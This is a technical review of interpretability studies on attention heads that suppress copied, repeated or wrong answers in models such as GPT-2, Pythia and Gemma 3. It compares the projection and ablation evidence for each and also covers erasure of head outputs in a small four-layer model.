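Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths between −1 and 1 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against these components switching suddenly to backup behaviour.

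The final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of a different quantity, so the two figures don't conflict. The interventions also differ, since removing a head often shortens the residual stream, while setting a neuron to its value for the opposite answer doesn't necessarily do so.

A component can have a negative slope without opposing the signal in the ordinary run, so a negative slope alone doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that self-repair is the release of opposition that already exists in the ordinary model. For example, with invented values of own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes nothing in the ordinary run and 1 when the signal is gone, which makes it a backup rather than a suppressor.

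The same problem affects their result for GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. Only two heads in that circuit are negative heads, so at least five of the seven are not. The straight line may therefore describe the responses of both backup heads and suppressing heads.

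## Suppressing heads whose removal hurts the task

The Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 Small work against the task because they lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. Several other models contain suppressing heads that lower the logit of the wrong name instead. For these heads, projection and removal agree in sign, since both show that the head supports the right answer.

### L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium

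*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the path patching of Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. It used 1,000 sentences, and in all of them the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. The circuit was largely the same as in GPT-2 Small, except that the one active negative head, L19H1, attended only to the second mention of the wrong name and lowered that name's logit. Its direct effect on the logit difference was the largest of any head in the model, including the heads that copy the right name.

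This ranking arises partly because copying the right name is spread across many heads in the last third of GPT-2 Medium, while L19H1 does most of the suppressing by itself.

The replacement also affects the size of the effect. In the example Merullo and colleagues use to explain their method, "Robert gave a ring to" becomes "Matthew gave a ring to". On the second sentence, L19H1 should suppress "Matthew", which is the right answer to the first. Patching in that output would therefore remove the suppression of the wrong name and add suppression of the right one, roughly doubling the effect. The copying heads' effects grow in the same way, because their replacement output copies the wrong name. The ranking of the heads may therefore be more reliable than the sizes of their effects.

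Merullo and colleagues then patched earlier heads' outputs into L19H1's queries to find what directs its attention. L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9 had the most influence. These are mostly different from the heads in layers 12 and 13 that direct the copying heads. If L19H1 and the copying heads receive separate signals, that would explain how the copying heads can attend to "Matthew" while L19H1 attends to "Robert". In GPT-2 Small, both kinds of head attend to the right name, and Merullo and colleagues speculate that only the larger model can keep the signals separate. They found no obvious pattern in what L16H0 and L18H2 attend to, so the content of the signal is unknown.

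### Is L19H1 one of the copy-suppressing heads?

Two GPT-2 Medium heads stood out in the copy-suppression test of McDougall and colleagues, and both lower the logit of the correct name. L19H1 is probably not one of them, because it lowers the logit of the incorrect name.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Merullo and colleagues rank a head as important if patching it makes the logit difference fall. Patching a head that opposes the right name has the opposite effect, so this ranking would leave such heads out. GPT-2 Medium may well contain suppressing heads of both kinds.

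L19H1's attention also fits poorly with copy suppression. Copying heads in several earlier layers have already written "Matthew" to the final position, so a head that attended to the leading prediction should attend to "Matthew". If L19H1 were matching on the name "Robert", it would probably attend to both mentions. It attends more to the second, which suggests that it uses something specific to that position, such as the information that the name is a repeat. Merullo and colleagues did not test this.

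### Directing the head at the wrong colours

A second task shows how much L19H1's usefulness depends on its attention. In the Colored Objects task, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

L19H1 was nearly inactive here. It put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, as inactive heads often do, and typically less than 5% on the colour words. Its direct effect was about 1% of the logit difference. Copying heads were promoting all three colours at this point, and each colour had appeared earlier, so a head that suppressed every predicted copy should have been more active.

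Merullo and colleagues then forced L19H1 to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, leaving its output-value part unchanged. Accuracy rose to 78.1%. Forcing three heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colours raised it to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes.

This intervention is not a way to improve the model's performance on the task, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose where the head should attend. It shows that L19H1 can suppress wrong colours as effectively as wrong names. The head's direct contribution on the unmodified task was small because of where it attended, not because it was unable to suppress colours. If the experimenters had directed its attention to the right colour instead, the same output-value part would presumably have lowered accuracy.

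### Three heads in Pythia

Dahiya and Blondin found helpful suppressing heads in three Pythia models. In each fully trained model, they mean-ablated every head, one at a time, and selected the head whose removal lowered the logit difference most. They computed the means over all token positions in all prompts with the same template.

This procedure could have selected a Name Mover, because it doesn't look at what a head writes. In all three models, however, the selected head attended from the final position to the second "John" and wrote against that name:

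| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second "John" | 93% | 34% | 53% |
| Projection onto "John" | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Logit difference, clean | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Logit difference, head removed | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| Ablation effect | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Accuracy, head removed | 78% | 90% | 99% |

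Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name has the higher logit. It can miss a large drop in the logit difference. Removing L11H0 from Pythia-1B, for example, cuts the logit difference by about half, but the model still ranks the right name first on almost every prompt.

The projections and ablation effects imply the same direction for each head's influence but differ on its size. Pythia-1B's head has the largest projection and the smallest ablation effect. One possible reason is that the projections concern only "John", while the ablation effects concern the difference between two names. If a head lowered "John" by 7 and "Mary" by 5, its direct contribution to the difference would be only 2. Another is that mean ablation leaves in place whatever suppression the head applies to names in general. Later components may also compensate for the head's removal. Dahiya and Blondin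 don't distinguish between these explanations.

Having the largest ablation effect does not make these heads the most important in their models, because self-repair can shrink a Name Mover's ablation effect. A suppressing head with no substitutes can therefore have a larger ablation effect than a Name Mover whose direct contribution is just as large.

### The same heads early in training

Early in training, when these models still prefer "John", the heads have hardly begun to suppress it. Like L8H9 at step 2,000, the heads in the other two models attended little to "John". At their lowest points, L12H12 put 6% of its attention on the second "John" and L11H0 put 1%, and both had projections close to zero.

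Dahiya and Blondin give no ablation effect for any of the three heads at this stage, but they also multiplied the early L8H9's output by 2, 4, 8 and 16, which allows a rough estimate for that head. Doubling the output raised the logit difference from −0.753 to −0.744. If removing it had about the same effect in the other direction, the ablation effect would be about 0.01, compared with 2.66 at the end of training. Even at 16 times its normal output, the head raised the logit difference only to −0.535. To become the mature head, L8H9 therefore has to learn where to attend and what to write, rather than just scale up its output.

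Dahiya and Blondin measured both stages directly in two of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 Small. After 1,500 steps, both models strongly preferred the wrong name, and removing the head that later became most helpful changed the logit difference by about 0.002. By the end of training, the ablation effects were 1.93 and 1.51. The heads were L10H10 in one model and L10H7 in the other (a different head from L10H7 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small). Dahiya and Blondin call both suppressing heads but report only their ablation effects. Removing a Name Mover could have the same effect, so these two cases are weaker evidence about suppression than the Pythia heads.

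A task about capital cities gave a similar result. The prompt states the capitals of two countries, and the model must then give the first capital again, so the second is a likely wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000, then rose to 92% by the end of training. The head that lowered the wrong capital's score in the trained model had an ablation effect of 0.03 at step 2,000, −0.04 at step 3,000 and 1.33 at the end.

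More than one suppressing head develops in this way. In the released Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin identified a group of 14 heads that lower the repeated name at the end of training, and they found a similar group of 15 in a version they trained themselves. They saved the second model often enough to see that its copying heads were already doing measurable harm at step 1,800, while the suppressing group became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

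### What the transplant adds

Transplanting the mature heads into the early models closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference. It also raised accuracy, which had been between 29% and 36%, to 69% in Pythia-160M, 89% in Pythia-410M and 81% in Pythia-1B.

To test whether any well-trained head would help an early model, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight randomly chosen heads at once, excluding the suppressing head and the 20 heads that wrote most strongly towards the right name. The transplant closed 11% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 6% in Pythia-1B, and made Pythia-160M slightly worse.

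They also inserted the mature head's activations, rather than its parameters, into the early model. Inserting L8H9's activations raised the logit difference by 0.58, while inserting those of a head with output of similar size raised it by only 0.01, so the size of the inserted signal doesn't explain the improvement.

Suppression accounts for only part of the mature behaviour. In Pythia-410M, transplanting L12H12 alone closed 68% of the gap, and also transplanting the eight heads that write most strongly towards the right name raised this to 88%.

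### Do these heads respond to a prediction or to repetition?

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small attends to a name because earlier components predict it. L8H9 could be responding to a prediction of "John" in the same way, or to the fact that "John" occurs twice. The sentences alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the repeated name is always the wrong candidate.

L8H9 cannot be responding to the Name Movers, because none of them is in an earlier layer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), drawing on a 2024 analysis, lists four in Pythia-160M: L8H2, L8H10, L9H4 and L10H7. Other heads in earlier layers might still supply a prediction of "John". Of the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found copying the wrong name early in training, 12 are in layers 2 to 7. But the group as a whole did much less harm, and did it less consistently, by the end of training, so it is unclear how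 much of this signal remains for L8H9 in the trained model.

One experiment suggests that the heads use information about repetition. Dahiya and Blondin ran each trained model on a sentence with a different name in place of the second "John" and saved the output of the first MLP layer. They then inserted this output into a run on the original sentence. Attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68% in Pythia-160M, from 34% to 16% in Pythia-410M and from 53% to 28% in Pythia-1B. Almost none of this effect came through a direct connection from the MLP layer to the head, so other components must pass the information on.

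This result fits both explanations. The saved output lacks the repetition, but it also encodes a different name, such as "Alice", at the position of the second "John". If a head attends to "John" because the model predicts "John", the match at that position would be weaker and the head would attend to it less.

The transplants also suggest that L8H9 doesn't need a confident prediction. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave "John" a mean probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on 98.7% of prompts its top prediction was neither name. The transplanted L8H9 still suppressed "John" well enough to raise accuracy to 69%. A weak prediction might be enough, because attention depends on how a position's score compares with those of the other positions.

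Two experiments from McDougall and colleagues' study of L10H7 could help settle the question. The first replaces the output of earlier copying heads, only where it feeds into L8H9's queries, with their output on sentences that use other names. "John" would still occur twice, so a head that responds to repetition should hardly be affected. The second calculates from the weights whether an unembedding row in the query makes the head attend to the matching token. The result would be easier to interpret in Pythia than in GPT-2, because Pythia embeds and unembeds tokens with separate matrices, which makes a predicted token easier to distinguish from the current one. Dahiya and Blondin ran neither test on the three heads.

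### Heads that rule out digits in a Sudoku

A transformer trained without ordinary text also suppresses wrong answers. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a model with eight layers of eight heads on the steps of a program that solves Sudoku puzzles. In a Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit once. The model's vocabulary has 729 tokens for placing a digit, one for each cell and digit pair. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

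Many of the heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow projected these heads' outputs onto the vocabulary at the point where the clues end and the model makes its first move. A head assigned to a column lowered the logits for placing a 7 anywhere in that column if the column already contained a 7, and raised them if it did not. Because the same head promotes some tokens and suppresses others, these are not negative heads in the strict sense.

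To check the projection, they mean-ablated three of the heads, using averages over 1,280 other puzzles. They measured the logits of illegal placements in the head's own region and in another region of the same kind:

| The head's region | Change in illegal logits, own region | Change in illegal logits, other region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
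| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each change is the ablated value minus the clean value, so a positive number means removing the head raised the logits of illegal moves. These logits rose in one region and fell slightly in the other, so a uniform shift of all logits can't explain the result.

Projection and ablation both indicate that each head suppresses illegal moves in its own region. The ablation probably understates the suppression, because the average output substituted for the head's own still lowers digits according to how often they are present. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not measure how many more puzzles the model fails without these heads. Raising the illegal moves by about one logit would not cause failures if the legal moves still had much higher logits.

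This also differs from L10H7's copy suppression. When a 7 in one cell causes a head to lower the logit for a 7 in another, the suppressed token has not appeared in the puzzle. The head seems to respond to which digits are on the board rather than to what the model is about to predict. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not fully explain how the heads select where to attend, so the model's predictions may still play a role.

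### Opposite effects within one model

Pythia-160M contains both suppressing heads that help the task and suppressing heads that harm it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists L8H9 as a "positive" copy suppression head, because it improves performance by lowering the wrong name in the sentence, and L9H5 as a "negative" one, because it harms performance by lowering the right name. The sign of a head's output therefore doesn't show whether the head helps unless we also know which token it lowers and whether that token is right. The same caution applies to heads that demote a copied false answer. Campregher et al. found in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* that strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts.

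A positive output alone is no more informative than a negative one. Two of the Name Movers on the list, L8H2 and L10H7, are also among the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found copying "John" at step 2,000. As a group, these 21 heads lowered the logit difference at that step but became useful later in training. A head that copies whatever name it attends to can change from harmful to helpful if its attention moves from "John" to "Mary", even if its output-value part stays the same.

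Researchers can easily overlook a helpful suppressing head if they plot only contributions to the logit difference. A head that lowers the "John" logit by 2 and a Name Mover that raises the "Mary" logit by 2 both appear as +2. Plotting contributions to each name's logit separately distinguishes them.

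## Heads that demote a copied or negated answer

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. Given "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". A head that lowers the logit of "Google" makes the model more likely to predict "Apple", even if the head carries no information about who developed the iPhone. As with the heads that lower "John", the logit difference alone does not distinguish this head from one that raises the logit of "Apple".

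### A "memory head" in Pythia

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this conflict with capital cities. They paired countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question asking for Poland's capital. They counted how often the model's answer contained the memorised city, "Warsaw", and how often the city from the prompt, "London".

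To find the responsible heads, they subtracted each head's direct contribution to one city from its direct contribution to the other. In Pythia-1.4B, they identified L15H7 as a "memory head" that favours the memorised city, and multiplied its output by a constant. A negative constant, which reverses the head's output, raised the share of answers with the prompt's city from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only to 50%.

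Both results fit a head that recalls "Warsaw", but they also fit a head that suppresses "London", because reversing a suppressing head makes it promote the token. Reversing the head also increased the number of answers that began by repeating the prompt's phrase "The capital of [country] is", from 7,961 to 57,440. Yu and colleagues suggest that weakening the head makes the model copy more from the prompt. This would be expected if L15H7 normally suppresses copying, but a model that has lost access to the memorised city might also copy more.

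They also used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the head can write, and projected these onto the vocabulary. Many of the top tokens were places and nationalities, so they concluded that the head promotes geographical information. However, the decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. The lists show that the head affects geographical tokens, but not whether it raises or lowers their logits.

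The intervention did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts from many subjects with false alternatives. There, scaling the heads reduced both the true and the false answers. L15H7 is therefore unlikely to be a general head for true statements.

### GPT-2's negative heads appear to favour facts

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 CounterFact examples each for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt starts with "Redefine:", gives a false statement, and then repeats the sentence up to the missing word. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. When the prompt included the false statement, GPT-2 Small preferred the false token 96% of the time.

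They scored each head by

Δ(h) = D(h, false token) − D(h, true token)

where D is the head's direct contribution, here without the final normalisation. The heads with the largest positive scores were the three Name Movers and L10H10, one of the backup heads. L10H7 and L11H10, the two negative heads from the name task, supplied 33% and 37% of the total negative score. By this measure, they are the model's main heads in favour of the fact.

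When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 Small gave the fact fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Projection and removal both indicate that the heads favour the fact, but neither result shows how they do so.

When each token was scored separately, L10H7 and L11H10 contributed −1.13 and −1.05 to the false token, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Their contributions to the true token were below the average for their layers. Both heads attended mainly to the false token. Ortu and colleagues concluded that the heads favour the true token by suppressing the false one, not by promoting the true one.

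This still leaves open whether the heads penalise the token because it is false or because it is a copy. These hypothetical heads all have the same score on the iPhone prompt:

| What the head does | Adds to "Google" | Adds to "Apple" | Δ | Adds to "Apple" if the prompt says "Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the fact | 0 | +1.1 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Suppresses false statements | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |
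| Suppresses copied tokens | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The last column distinguishes them. If the prompt correctly states that Apple developed the iPhone, a head that suppresses copies should suppress "Apple", the right answer. Its Δ, still calculated with "Google" as the false token, would change from −1.1 to +1.1, although the head would be doing the same thing in both prompts.

### Strengthening the heads

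Campregher et al. ran this test in their reproduction of Ortu et al.'s work, using the same two models and datasets and adapting the original code. The intervention takes the attention weight that a head gives to the copied token when the model makes its prediction, and multiplies it by a number α. They applied it to L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small, and to L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 in Pythia-6.9B. Because the change comes after the softmax, the weights on other tokens stay the same, so the intervention scales only the part of the head's output that comes from the copied token.

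With false statements in the prompt, GPT-2 Small gave the fact this often:

| α | Share of prompts answered with the fact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% |
| 1 (unmodified) | 4.12% |
| 2 | 13.77% |
| 5 | 50.32% |
| 10 | 52.74% |
| 100 | 0.70% |

Ortu and colleagues had reported a similar rise to about 50% in both models, from about 30% in Pythia-6.9B. They give 5 rather than 10 as the best value for GPT-2 Small, but the two produce nearly the same result. At 100, the model mostly produces tokens that are neither the fact nor the false answer.

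The result for α = 0 matches the 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues found after ablating both heads. If they removed the heads' whole output, nearly all of the heads' effect on this task comes from attending to the copied token. But they do not describe the ablation, so it may have been the same intervention as setting α to 0.

As a control, Campregher et al. strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 Small. For α up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer, so the rise in factual answers depends on the choice of heads.

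Campregher et al. also replaced "Redefine" with nine other introductions, including "Repeat" and "This is true". The important heads in GPT-2 Small still favoured the same answer, with only limited changes in strength. Changing the form of the sentences made more difference. The best result came at α = 5 when the false statement and the unfinished sentence had different forms (56% to 77% of answers were factual), and at α = 10 when they had the same form (33% to 53%). They suggest that matching sentences make the model copy more strongly, so more suppression is needed to overcome the copying.

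### Many of the recovered facts were also in the prompt

A model can answer a higher share of prompts correctly without recalling more facts. In 62% of GPT-2 Small's prompts, the right answer is part of the subject's name. For example, Yu and colleagues quote a CounterFact prompt that asks who created the "Apple A5", which a model can answer by copying "Apple" from the subject.

At α = 10, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer on 71% of the prompts that contained it in this way, but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. This would be expected if the heads only lower the false token, because something else then has to supply the answer. In GPT-2 Small, that answer is often another word from the prompt.

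The intervention increases attention only to the false token, which prevents the heads from suppressing "Apple" more strongly in such a prompt. The experimenter chooses that token's position knowing which statement is false, so the improvement doesn't show that the heads can select it without this help.

The difference between the two kinds of prompt was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B. When the subject did not contain the answer, strengthening the three heads raised the share of facts recalled from about 30% to about 40%. The larger model can apparently recall more of the facts once the false answer is weaker.

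### What happens when the copied statement is true

In the decisive test, Campregher et al. replaced the false token in every prompt with the true one and strengthened the same heads. This should have little effect if the heads respond only to falsehood, but should make the model worse if they suppress copies.

GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at α = 10, and the wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Accuracy was already declining at lower values of α, so extreme settings that disrupt the model are not the only cause.

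Campregher et al. conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. This agrees with how L10H7 behaves on ordinary text, where it also suppresses correct copies. They also see a hint of the same limitation in the earlier work on Pythia-1.4B, where strengthening heads that favoured the fact helped little. They say that factual answers never exceeded 20% there, but Yu and colleagues report 50% for the full set of capital-city prompts.

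The test rules out a head that ignores true statements, but not one that responds to them more weakly. Suppose a head gives a false token 40% of its attention and a true token 10%. Multiplying both by 10 would produce strong suppression in both cases and hide the difference. The sizes of the accuracy changes can't settle this either. After a true statement, copying and recall support the same token, so its lead over other tokens is probably larger and the same amount of suppression changes fewer answers. Comparing the heads' attention and direct contributions on unmodified true and false prompts would be more informative.

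"General" here also refers to truth, not to subject matter. Campregher et al. found that a head's score depends strongly on the kind of answer, such as a location or a language. In GPT-2 Small, the main heads kept the same sign in every category. In Pythia-6.9B, L20H18 strongly favoured the fact for locations and languages but had little effect for organisations. L24H5 favoured the false token for locations and the fact for languages, so it looks irrelevant when its score is averaged over the whole dataset (mean 0.03, standard deviation 0.78). The score does not show whether the head favours a token by copying or by suppression.

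It is less clear that a few heads play this role in other models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also reproduced the main 2024 findings, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads.

### Answering a question that contains "not"

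A model may also need to avoid an answer that the prompt does not mention, such as "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested eight models on pairs of ordinary and negated questions in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases.

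Yoon and colleagues examined the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to see what happens when a model succeeds. They looked for heads whose attention changed most under negation. One of them, L31H13, normally attends to words such as "Spain", from which the model can work out the original answer. Negation cut the head's attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6% on factual questions where the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% on those where it repeated the original answer.

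They then reversed parts of this change on 1,540 questions that the model had handled correctly. They ran the negated question, but gave selected components the outputs they had produced on the ordinary one. They measured the gap

g = log p(alternative) − log p(original answer)

and expressed the result as a share of the whole change that negation had caused:

gap shift = (g_negated − g_restored) / (g_negated − g_ordinary)

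A shift of 0% means that restoring the component did not change the gap, and 100% means that it returned the gap to its value on the ordinary question.

| What they restored | Change in log-probability, original answer | Change in log-probability, alternative | Gap shift | Gap shift, random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L31H13, only the part from words like "Spain" | +0.129 | −0.028 | 0.8% | |
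| Five heads, whole output | +3.438 | −2.336 | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 MLP neurons | +4.053 | −2.467 | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both the heads and the neurons | +4.937 | −4.548 | 35.2% | 2.2% |

For L31H13, the changes make the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative about 3% less probable. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but the effect is less than one hundredth of that of negation. The five heads together have a much larger effect, and comparison with random sets from the same layers shows that this isn't just a result of altering any five heads. In the smaller 4-billion-parameter version, the contrast was weaker, at 29.5% for the selected heads and 12.0% for random ones.

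Yoon and colleagues chose the five heads by how much their attention changed, and restored everything those heads wrote, not only what came from words like "Spain". They say that two of the five, L25H8 and L31H12, mainly carry information about the kind of answer required, such as a city. The 21.4% therefore does not measure five heads doing the same job as L31H13.

### How far this resembles copy suppression

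In both cases, attention heads make the model less likely to give an answer that it would otherwise favour. L31H13 appears to do this in the opposite way from L10H7, however:

| | L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | L31H13 in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to | An earlier copy of the predicted token | Words that help the model find the answer |
| Attention when it demotes the answer | Higher | Lower |
| What it writes | Opposition to the token | Less support for the answer |

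L31H13's output supports the original answer on ordinary questions, and negation weakens this support. Yoon and colleagues therefore interpret the change as weaker retrieval. A question like the one about Spain also contains no earlier "Madrid" for a copy-suppressing head to attend to.

Projecting the change in a head's output can hide this distinction. In one example, where the original answer was "Red" and the model's alternative was "Blue", the change in L31H13's output pointed away from variants of "Red". But a head whose direct contribution to the answer falls from +3 to +1 shows the same change as one whose contribution falls from 0 to −2, and only the second opposes the answer. Restoring the ordinary output would raise the contribution by 2 in both cases, so that intervention can't distinguish them either. The change in L31H13's output also pointed towards words related to black rather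 than "Blue", which suggests that other components select the alternative.

L25H8 is a better candidate for a head that actually opposes the original answer. Removing its output from the negated run raised that answer's log-probability by 1.468 and lowered the alternative's by 0.489. But in 36 examples, the projection of its output supported possible answers of the right kind, with or without negation. Later components may turn this general support against the original answer, but Yoon and colleagues do not separate the head's direct and indirect effects. The removal result also fits poorly with their summary that removing such heads makes the model less inclined towards all answers in the category.

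Most of the suppression may happen outside the heads. Yoon and colleagues took factual questions on which Gemma 3 12B had repeated its original answer, and removed what five heads contributed from words like "Spain". They chose the heads whose attention to such words dropped most, so this set differs from the earlier five. The model still repeated its answer on 94.9% of the questions. Doubling the effect of negation on the 256 neurons instead reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

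None of these experiments tests for copy suppression directly. A direct test could use a prompt that contains the answer, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain. What is not the capital of Spain?" It would measure whether any of the heads attend more to "Madrid" when earlier layers predict it, and whether their output then lowers the logit of "Madrid".

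## Erasure in a four-layer model: when the projection counts a signal that is later removed

A later component can also cancel an earlier one's output without responding to any predicted token. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small language model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. A head in its first layer appears to favour particular next tokens, but heads two layers later remove most of what it writes. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from a revised version by the same four researchers, cited as Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024).

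### Why a model might clear its residual stream

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a model has components. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts 46,080 neurons and attention channels (the separate dimensions of the heads' outputs) in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. They all write to a vector of 768 numbers, so they have to share directions. Because of this shortage, Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space, a role known as memory management.

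Dao and colleagues break this down into four steps:

1. An early component writes a vector to the residual stream.
2. Other components read the vector and use it.
3. A later component reads the vector and writes its negative, which removes it.
4. Later components reuse the direction for something else, or the unembedding reads it.

The 2024 version calls the first three steps erasure. The experiments cover the writing and the removal, but they don't identify a component that uses the vector in between or one that reuses the direction afterwards, so making room is a plausible but unobserved reason for the erasure.

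### The projection ratio

To measure how much of a head's output is still in the residual stream, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the early head's output, and a is either the residual stream at some later point or the output of another component. The ratio is the share of b that a contains. For example, if b is (2, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 1, so b is fully present. If a later head then writes (−1, 3), that head's ratio is −0.5, and the stream becomes (1, 8), with a ratio of 0.5. Because the ratios add up, we can calculate how much of b each head removes.

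Swapping the vectors a and b would change the later head's ratio in this example from −0.5 to −0.2. The methods section of the 2024 version swaps them when it describes the search for erasing heads, but the reported results use the order given here.

A ratio of 0 means the residual stream has no remaining projection onto b. The information b carried may still be in the stream, since another component could have moved it to a different direction.

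### One writing head and six erasing heads

GELU-4L has four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Janiak and colleagues ran it on 300 random samples of its training data and tracked the output of every component through the later layers. Erasure was clearest for head L0H2. The residual stream's projection ratio onto this head's output rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2.

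Six of the eight heads in layer 2, L2H2 to L2H7, consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output, with the middle half of cases between 70.0% and 112.8%. In at least a quarter of cases, the six heads wrote more than was needed to cancel L0H2. Dao and colleagues believe the variation depends mostly on the position in the text rather than on what the text is about.

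These numbers don't show whether the six heads respond to L0H2 or write a fixed vector that happens to point the opposite way. To check this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values. The heads' queries and keys still included L0H2's output, so their attention did not change, and every other component received its normal input. The projection ratio after the layer 2 heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the heads reading L0H2's output through their values.

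It is less clear how the heads erase the right vector. A head can cancel L0H2's output at the current position only if it attends to that position or to another with a similar vector. L0H2 resembles heads that carry information about a token's position, though its function isn't clear. If its output changes little across neighboring positions, the erasing heads could attend to any nearby position and still write roughly the right vector. The researchers did not test this explanation.

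### Two large contributions that partly cancel

L0H2's output happens to point towards some tokens' unembedding rows and away from others, so the head contributes directly to those tokens' logits. The erasing heads' direct contributions have the opposite sign.

Janiak and colleagues used 30 samples of text, which gave about 30,000 positions. At each position, they calculated L0H2's direct contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. They did the same for the erasing heads, but used only the part of those heads' output that depends on L0H2. To isolate that part, they took the heads' normal output and subtracted their output computed without L0H2 in their values.

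The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. For each unit L0H2 appears to add to the logit difference, the erasing heads subtract about 0.61 on average, which is well short of complete cancellation. The correlation also means that the line accounts for only about half of the variation, so the amount left over differs a lot between positions.

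The 61% is lower than the 90.7% partly because the two figures measure different things. The 90.7% is the share removed along L0H2's own output. The 61% is measured along the direction that separates two tokens, which the erasing heads can also affect through the rest of their output. The 61% also excludes any erasure that doesn't depend on reading L0H2.

Someone who projected the erasing heads' whole output onto the vocabulary could easily miss the cancellation. When Dao and colleagues did this, the correlation was only −0.159, probably because the heads also have other functions that affect the same logits.

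The projection's arithmetic is correct, because the sum of all direct contributions includes both L0H2's entry and the opposite entries of the erasing heads. But L0H2's entry by itself does not measure the head's influence on the prediction.

### Four misleading prompts

To construct clear counterexamples, the researchers looked for tokens whose unembedding rows consistently align with L0H2's output. They chose four and wrote a prompt for each that made the token a natural continuation:

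| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class that breaks off after "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

In each case, L0H2's direct contribution substantially favours the top prediction. From the first prompt alone, one might conclude that the head detects a choice between top and bottom.

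The researchers then replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 different samples. Its direct contribution hardly changed, so L0H2 writes towards "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. When they repeated the test on the four heads with the largest direct contributions to these predictions, those contributions changed a great deal.

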